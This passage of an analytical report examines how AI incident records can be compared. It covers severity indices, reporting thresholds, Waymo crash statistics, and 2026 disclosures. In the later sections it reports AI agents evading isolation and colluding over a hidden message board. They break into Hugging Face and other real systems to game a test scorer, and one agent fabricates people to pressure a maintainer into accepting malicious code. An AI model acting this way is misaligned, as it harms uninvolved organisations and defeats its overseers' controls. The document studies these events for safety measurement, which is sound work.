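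Environmental harm, which had the lowest score before, now has the highest, with an index of 0.461, because nearly all the incidents are at the bottom level. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. The index formula avoids arbitrary distances between the five levels by treating them alike, but this also ignores their order. It would give 0.462 whether every incident were negligible or catastrophic.

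Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest it may help identify harms that deserve a closer look. That is hard to accept for environmental harm, where the index is high because there were almost no serious incidents. For assessing the worst case, a count of incidents at levels 4 and 5 would be more informative than either measure.

### The minimum severity for entry

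Many records exclude incidents below a certain size. Raising that minimum doesn't change the largest incident, as long as the incident is still above the new minimum and someone has reported it in full. Nearly every other statistic changes, as B's 100 losses show.

| Minimum loss for entry | Incidents | Median loss | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | $3,900 | $163,500 | $10 million |
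| $10,000 | 31 | $39,000 | $520,000 | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 10 | $339,000 | $1.55 million | $10 million |

Someone who compared B's average under the highest minimum with another developer's average under the lowest could easily conclude that B's typical failure was ten times as costly, even if the two agents were identical.

The minimum affects fitted tails too. An exponential tail fitted to the amounts above the minimum has an estimated scale of about $162,000 with all 100 losses and $1.45 million with only the ten largest. A power law fits B's losses better, and its exponent is the same above every minimum in the table. But with ten losses instead of 100, the standard error of ξ rises from about 0.2 to 0.6, which makes any forecast much less certain. In real records the estimate of ξ may also change, as it did when Wheatley and colleagues included nuclear accidents below $20 million.

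It matters whether the largest incident has been reported in full, because a loss that at first looks too small to enter the record may turn out to be the largest once all the costs are known. Merging can also determine whether an incident enters at all. With a minimum of $10 million, a record that kept the four losses of $3 million, $4 million, $5 million and $8 million separate would include none of them, while a record that merged the first three would include one incident of $12 million.

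### Legal definitions

Laws that require developers to report incidents set some of the highest minimums for what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had such requirements for general-purpose AI as of November 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds another requirement from 2027. The table summarises the American and European rules, as Gomez and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues describe them.

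| Rule | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents", including harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage |
| New York, RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents", such as serious harm to health or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
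| EU Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that have signed it | Serious incidents under the Act, with deadlines for each report |

Most of these rules apply only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. According to Gomez and colleagues, the only SB 53 trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls.

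According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, the Code of Practice requires signatories to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. They must also monitor news, research and incident databases for incidents they might otherwise miss.

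California's $1 billion threshold is easy to apply but very high. B's $10 million loss is 1% of that amount, and even a $25.6 million scam that Wei and Heim cite as a high-profile case of AI-related harm is less than 3%. If neither developer had any other reportable event, A and B would both have empty records. A reader could conclude from an empty record only that no loss had reached the threshold, provided the developer had noticed and reported everything it should.

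Whether harm reaches the threshold also depends on whether related incidents are merged. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and, according to Gomez and colleagues, has no provision for adding related incidents together. If one faulty update caused $3 million of damage at each of 400 firms, the total would be $1.2 billion. Whether the developer had to report it could depend on whether the update counted as one incident or 400.

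The EU definition sets a lower but vaguer threshold. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no agreed way to measure when harm to a person's health becomes serious. To detect breaches of fundamental rights, a developer also has to work out which laws apply and what would count as evidence of a breach in its own data. Two developers could therefore follow the rule in good faith and report different events.

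One suggested middle course is the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses. The rules also require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, which removes one way for a large failure to stay below the thresholds.

For now, none of the AI laws gives outsiders a record they can use to compare developers. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure, and that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

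### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also tested whether criteria of this kind identify the incidents that matter. They wrote eight criteria of their own, drawing on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten documented cases to see which would lead to an international response.

Five of the ten cases met the criteria for escalation. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two more led to an alert, a lower level of response. One was the Moltbook exposure. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

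The remaining three cases did not meet the criteria. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A case about AI that selected military targets was out of scope because existing laws exclude military systems. In the last case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. This case failed the first criterion because the AI didn't cause the attack, though it might have given warning of it. The exclusion is consistent with the definition of an AI incident, but it shows that a record based on such a definition can omit some of the most serious failures of a developer's safety procedures.

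Harms that accumulate were the hardest to classify. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that a single image might rate level 2 or 3 but that the whole pattern reached level 4 or 5. The pattern met the criteria only because one of them groups incidents with a common cause. Even then, the result depended on judgement, since the case didn't reach level 4 in any category on the quantified scale.

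Psychological harm from chatbots may not occur as separate incidents that can be grouped. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Counting such a continuing condition as an incident would keep the alarm on permanently, but the record would omit the condition if it weren't counted. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate and raising an alarm when it rises by more than a set tolerance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can also detect such a rise, but it needs regular data that developers don't currently publish.

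The study is better at finding gaps than at measuring how common they are, because ten cases can't represent all AI incidents and the researchers chose them to cover particular risks. They acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently. The study also doesn't show how many minor incidents the criteria would escalate by mistake, which a regulator would need to know before adopting the criteria.

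### Broad and narrow definitions

The main argument for a broad definition is that it gives early warning. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so engineers can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Some dangers also leave little time to act after the first confirmed harm. International health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues want similar rules for events such as the theft of a model's weights. Often only the developer can detect such a theft, but it can't see what the thieves do next. If the law requires a report only after harm is proven, nobody may be able to connect the harm to the theft.

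A narrow definition makes records easier to compare. People are more likely to agree that a customer lost more than $1 million than that a customer nearly did. The number of near misses also depends on how hard a developer looks for them, so a broad definition can make the most careful developer appear the most dangerous. But a very narrow definition leaves too few incidents to estimate the tail of the severity distribution, and it can exclude even large harms if they are slow or scattered.

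A record's purpose also affects which incidents it contains. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them, and find that few reporting systems in other industries do both. People are less willing to report their own mistakes if a regulator may fine them. American aviation therefore has a voluntary system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. Such a system can collect many near misses, but its reports would be a poor basis for ranking airlines because they depend on who chooses to report.

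A record can serve both purposes to some extent if it accepts incidents broadly and states, for each one, whether harm occurred, whether the event was a test, how large the loss was and which other entries share its cause. A reader could then leave out the near misses, merge the linked losses and apply the same minimum to A and B before comparing their worst incidents. The reader could not, however, recover incidents that the record's keeper never entered.

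## Driving records with known mileage

To compare AI systems' incident records fairly, we need to know how much people used each system, even if the records define incidents clearly and contain no duplicates. Records for self-driving cars come closest to meeting this condition. American companies must report their crashes to a federal regulator, at least one company publishes its mileage, and police grade injuries on a common scale. These records should therefore be the best public evidence of how dangerous an AI system is at its worst.

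### What companies have to report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that operate automated driving systems to report crashes under its Standing General Order. According to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the order covers crashes with only minor damage as well as every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Most data on human drivers come from police reports, but NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

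A total count of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's velocity by less than 1 mph. If NHTSA raised its damage threshold enough to exclude these crashes, Waymo's count would drop sharply even if its cars drove no differently. NHTSA does change the reporting form. For example, the third amendment to the order removed the zip code of each crash in 2025, and NHTSA restored it that September. Injury counts are less sensitive to the damage threshold because companies must report crashes with injuries regardless of the damage.

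American police grade injuries on the KABCO scale, which runs from K (killed) through A (incapacitating), B (non-incapacitating) and C (possible injury) to O (property damage only). Waymo gives each crash the grade of its worst injury, whether or not the injured person was in a Waymo car. A crash that kills one person and a crash that kills five both get a K, and the federal form doesn't record how many people were hurt. The top grade can hide large differences between the worst events, as can the top level of the nuclear scale.

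### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. For reported injuries, which occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, the same rule gives less than 4 million miles.

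By 2016, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that year that 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to reach the larger figure, 275 million. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they probably passed 275 million in early July, since Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million by the end of March. Waymo accumulated these miles by running a taxi service, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that companies couldn't drive this far before releasing their cars to the public.

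The requirement also rises with every death. These figures use the 2013 death rate and treat deaths as independent.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so its comparison doesn't report them separately. At the 2013 rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles.

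Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo would need about 40 more years to drive that far at its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter. A safer fleet would need even longer because it would drive more miles before having 96 deaths.

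*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputes these calculations, arguing that RAND, the supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo relied on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism applies more to the estimates of billions of miles than to the estimate of 275 million, which doesn't depend on the approximation. Kalra and Paddock also restricted the approximation to records with more than 30 events.

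The blog Driverless Future raises a different objection, that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Given its figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, the change would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 300 million miles. Fatal crashes are the better unit, since deaths in the same crash aren't independent. The choice of year matters about as much, because the 2024 rate of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would lower the requirement to 250 million. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, Waymo's mileage in June would have met the 250 million requirement but not the 300 million one.

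### Waymo's crashes by severity

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published. The ranges use a standard method for rare events, which treats the human rate as exact, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
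|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The categories overlap, so the three most severe crashes are also among the 183. A count of three is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but the actual rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate. The upper end of that range is 14 times the lower end, while for crashes with any injury the upper end is only about a third higher than the lower end.

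Three crashes are also far too few to fit a tail. They can't establish how often a serious crash would kill someone, let alone several people. Waymo checks police reports to confirm serious injuries, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If one such case were confirmed, the count would rise by a third.

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. The typical human crash may be a poor guide to the worst Waymo crash.

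Earlier studies covered fewer miles but also found large reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles. Their 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Both of the team's papers appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The smaller reduction for police-reported crashes shows how much the result can depend on the minimum severity a crash needs to be counted.

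Insurance claims provide another check. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later comparison over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Some injury claims are normal in a longer record, and their appearance is not evidence that the cars had become more dangerous.

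Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics, but this can hide changes in the crash rate over time. An earlier dataset on its website had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which leaves about 46 for the 200.2 million miles since then. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The software may have improved, but Waymo also entered new cities and revised its methods over time. There were only three serious crashes, too few for a useful comparison between the two periods.

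### Objections to the benchmark

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's involvement in crashes per mile with the number of human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

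For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows of the table are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

Where a company operates affects the result more than this correction does. Waymo's injury crash rates are fairly similar in Los Angeles and San Francisco, at 0.86 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human rates are 2.49 and 6.71. Waymo's reduction is therefore 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. Even at its Los Angeles rate, Waymo would show an 87% reduction in San Francisco. Ranking two developers by percentage reduction could therefore favor the one operating in the city where human drivers crash more often.

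The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. That makes it suitable for testing whether replacing today's driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car. The second insurance study partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with newer vehicles, many with driver assistance. The reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is much harder because nobody has reliable figures for the miles they drive.

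Critics also question the scope of the evidence and who produces it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that there are few severe crashes and that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Some critics want more independent evaluations. Hawkins (2026) writes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything could contribute to a death that would not be included in crash rates.

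Waymo's involvement in the research is a good reason to replicate the findings, but not to dismiss them. The company publishes its mileage and the federal identification number of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. NHTSA can investigate missing reports. Outsiders can't as easily check earlier choices, such as which outcomes to compare and which roads to exclude. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praised Waymo's openness and hoped other companies would follow.

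Until more companies report their mileage, comparisons across the industry can't account for how far each company's vehicles have driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files federal reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. If rear-end collisions make up half of each of two companies' crashes, one company could still have ten times as many of them per mile as the other.

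### Press reports against mandatory reports

Researchers can also use driving records to test the public incident databases, which rely on news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. Its approach borrows from disease surveillance, where officials have to act on incomplete and delayed case counts.

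The two records had little in common. The database contained between zero and four incidents a month, while California's reports reached 22 in one month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months in either direction raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each record to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

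Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the clearest example. After it suspended operations in October 2023, its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press-based record, however, news coverage raised the measured risk slightly over the next six months. Someone with only that record could have concluded that the danger was growing just after a large fleet had left the road.

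California also requires companies to report their mileage, which Abraham and colleagues used to measure exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database had 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, while the rate per mile appeared to decline. The researchers suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. This is plausible, but the decline wasn't statistically significant. Some of the incidents also happened outside California, and the mileage doesn't include that driving.

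The severity ratings were less informative still. The researchers weighted each incident by its rating.

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

None of the 75 incidents was rated severe, although some were fatal. The three rated substantial were Cruise's crash in October 2023, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards wildfires. Fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 were rated lower. Abraham and colleagues explain that the ratings came from a field about national security, which seems to reflect an incident's effect on society rather than physical harm. They recommend using an injury scale such as KABCO instead.

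The wrong scale affected the total weight as well as the choice of worst incident. The 75 incidents have a total weight of 180. If the two fatal crashes had been rated severe, the total would have been about 275, and those two crashes would have made up more than a third of it. The researchers found weak signs that severity-weighted incidents were increasing, but a trend that leaves out the weight of known deaths can't show whether driving incidents were getting worse.

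### Programmes that ended after one crash

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and Uber suspended all its autonomous driving. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Abraham and colleagues attribute Cruise's exit from the market to that crash.

When a severe crash ends a programme, later comparisons can suffer from survivorship bias, because they include only the companies that haven't had such a crash. Suppose ten fleets each plan to drive 200 million miles and average one disastrous crash per 200 million miles. If the first such crash closes a fleet, about six will close and four will finish. The four survivors will have driven 800 million miles without a disaster. Applying the rule of three to those miles would give an upper bound of about 0.38 disastrous crashes per 100 million miles, which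 is below the true rate of 0.5.

The six closed fleets would have driven about 84 million miles each before their crashes. Including their miles and crashes gives six disasters in roughly 1.3 billion miles, or 0.46 per 100 million, which is close to the true rate. An analyst therefore needs the mileage of companies that have left the market as well as their worst crashes. A 2024 study compared crash rates in San Francisco for Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars, supervised autonomous cars and human Uber drivers. Because Cruise has left the market, an update of that study would have no new Cruise miles to include.

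A single crash can also make a small company look far more dangerous than it is. Suppose a developer, F, has driven 10 million miles and had one serious crash. Its crash rate would be nine times Waymo's, but a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such crash in that distance.

The worst crash can also look milder in initial reports than it was. Cruise later admitted that its initial report to federal regulators had left out the dragging, the part of the crash that made it so serious. Waymo's comparison also relies on initial federal reports, and the company requests police reports only for crashes it first reported as serious or fatal. If an injury seemed minor at first but later proved serious, the crash would still count among the 183 with any injury, but it could be missing from the three most serious.

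## Comparing developers by the incidents disclosed in 2026

Developers of AI agents publish nothing as complete as Waymo's mileage and crash numbers, but in 2026 several disclosed incidents along with some of the figures an outsider would need to compare developers.

### OpenAI's clean record

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had checked tens of millions of runs over five months, and none had reached its highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them in exercises where staff tried to provoke misbehaviour.

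Four months later, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The March record is much like C's. If the system had checked 20 million runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15 highest-severity runs per 100 million. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If there were 50,000, the bound implies less than a 1% chance that any of them would reach that severity, but about 700 took part in the break-in. Even if only a few of the 700 would have reached the highest level, the July agents were clearly not typical of the runs in the March record.

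OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several differences. The main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI began training in May or June. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking problems, instead of ordinary coding. They ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products and without the monitors OpenAI used for its coding agents.

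The missing monitors matter most to anyone who relied on the March figure. OpenAI could have continued the same record through July and still reported no highest-severity runs, because the record did not cover the break-in. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI also found that the public ChatGPT's safeguards (its instructions and surrounding software) could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop would not be enough to explain the clean record on its own. If 1.4% of the agents joined the attack (700 of 50,000), a hundredth of that rate would still produce about 2,800 cases in 20 million runs. The task and the model probably account for much of the remaining difference.

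The task mattered even within ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the attack. On average, an unsolved problem came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. A developer whose tests contain more unsolvable problems could therefore have a worse record than another developer, even with the same model.

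The March record was still reasonable evidence that severe misbehaviour was rare for the models, tasks and safeguards it covered, if the monitor would have noticed such misbehaviour. OpenAI's one check on the monitor was that it had flagged every interaction employees reported separately. But both employees and the monitor may miss an agent that hides what it is doing.

### What happened at Hugging Face

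The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents did instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible problems and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

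Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the damage listed in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, a user's account at another service, and OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

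Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI's list of incidents would therefore have been missing its worst incident for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

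A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. A record that included near misses could have had at least two entries before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

### How to enter the breach in a record

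People have counted the Hugging Face breach in very different units. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it was one attack by two models and about 700 agents, and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it. A record keeper has to make three choices before deciding whether it is OpenAI's worst incident.

| Choice | Option | OpenAI's largest entry |
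|---|---|---|
| What is one incident? | The whole attack | 41 servers and four code repositories at Hugging Face |
| | Each agent's actions | The part carried out by the most damaging agent |
| Do tests count? | Yes | The attack |
| | No | An unrelated incident with a released product |
| Which harm counts? | Actual harm | The stolen code, data and credentials |
| | Possible harm | Whatever a rater thinks the same access could have caused |

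Counting each agent separately would make the maximum look much smaller. There were about 17 attacking agents for every server on which they ran code, so most of the 700 entries would describe little or no damage. The entries would also share a cause, so they wouldn't be independent. While the attack was growing, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined it. For most purposes, it is better to record the attack as one entry that gives the number of agents.

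The number of agents is a poor measure of severity. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had believed only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company accepted METR's count. The new count made the attack look hundreds of times larger, but it didn't change how much Hugging Face had lost.

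Excluding tests is easier to defend, but a record should still include the attack on Hugging Face and label it as a test. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test, and the damage was as real as if a paying customer's agent had caused it. A customer who wants to know how dangerous ChatGPT is might reasonably leave the attack out, because it didn't happen during ordinary use of an OpenAI product and the main model behind it was never for sale.

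The choice between actual and possible harm is the hardest to make consistently. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital, which could be far worse. The actual victim was Hugging Face, and estimates of how much worse the attack could have been depend on which victim and safeguards the rater imagines. If one rater scores OpenAI's worst incident by possible harm and another scores Anthropic's by actual harm, the two scores can't be compared.

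### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. In each, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation while taking a hacking test from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access.

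The three incidents are hard to put in order of severity:

- Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it recognised that the target was real and continued.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network.
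- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the first incident the most serious in its impact. By number of affected systems, the worst would probably be the second, and by number of scanned targets, it would be the third. Anthropic's worst incident therefore depends on the measure, even though all three come from the same careful account.

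Irregular was also running the tests in which OpenAI and Meta models broke into real systems. The table includes the July attack for comparison.

| Developer | When | How it came to light | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (own test) | Main activity 8–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI traced it to its agents | Tens of thousands of agents |
| Anthropic (Irregular's tests) | April to July | Anthropic reviewed old runs | 141,006 runs |
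| OpenAI (Irregular's test) | Irregular reported it on 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI | Unknown |
| Meta (Irregular's test) | Became public in early August | Unclear | Unknown |

OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real website. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company for the same reason. The two incidents are closely similar, but neither developer says whether the models were taking the same test.

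Meta's case involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after the news site The Information revealed it. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls the statement "very brief and vague". An outsider can try to calculate an incident rate for Anthropic but not for Meta.

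The incidents at Irregular are weak evidence of differences between developers because they share a cause. A developer that used another testing company could have had an equally dangerous model and no break-in. The timing of the disclosures is also a poor guide to when the danger arose. Most came within about two weeks, but Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and neither of the two victims it managed to contact had noticed anything.

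Counting the OECD's entries for these incidents would give Anthropic one incident and Meta two, although Anthropic disclosed three and Meta disclosed one. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats Anthropic's three incidents as a single entry, while Meta's one incident has two entries. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies Meta's incident as harm to property, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. The worst harm in Meta's record would therefore depend on which entry was used.

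### Two rates from the same disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic gave enough information for a rough comparison of rates. The table again assumes that OpenAI launched 50,000 agents in the July test.

| | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50,000 | 141,006 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Runs involved in an incident, per 100,000 | 1,400 | 4.3 |

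The two developers look equally safe if we count incidents, but OpenAI looks about 330 times as dangerous if we count runs. The actual number of OpenAI's agents could be considerably higher or lower, but no plausible number would eliminate that difference.

Neither row compares the developers fairly. OpenAI's incident rate is based on one event and Anthropic's on three, so the 95% ranges are very wide, at about 0.05 to 11 incidents per 100,000 runs for OpenAI and 0.4 to 6.2 for Anthropic. The run rates count 700 cooperating agents as if each had decided independently to attack.

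The two figures also cover different ranges of tests. Anthropic's covers months of tests, most of which had no incident, while OpenAI's covers only the test that went wrong. Including OpenAI's uneventful tests would lower its rate. But many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may never have had a working internet connection. If only 10,000 did, the rate for those runs would be 14 times as high.

A mistake had left the internet open to Anthropic's models, so they didn't need to escape. Anthropic presents this as an important difference from OpenAI, whose agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. The distinction is fair when comparing how persistent the models were, but the open access also means that Anthropic's incidents don't show whether its models would have escaped from a properly isolated test.

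Of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped after recognising that its target was real. This would be consistent with newer models behaving better, but Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident. If one of the three was going to stop and age made no difference, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the newest. The models also faced different problems, which makes them harder to compare.

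### Seven models in the same tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came much closer to a fair comparison. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

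Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. AISI also published the number of runs for these two models, so we can calculate how often each went beyond its task.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) | 0.1–15% |
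| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0–8% |

In the worst incident, also from Mythos 5, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions included opening accounts with outside services and making one of its own servers reachable from the internet. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, so the difference in severity is in what the agents attempted.

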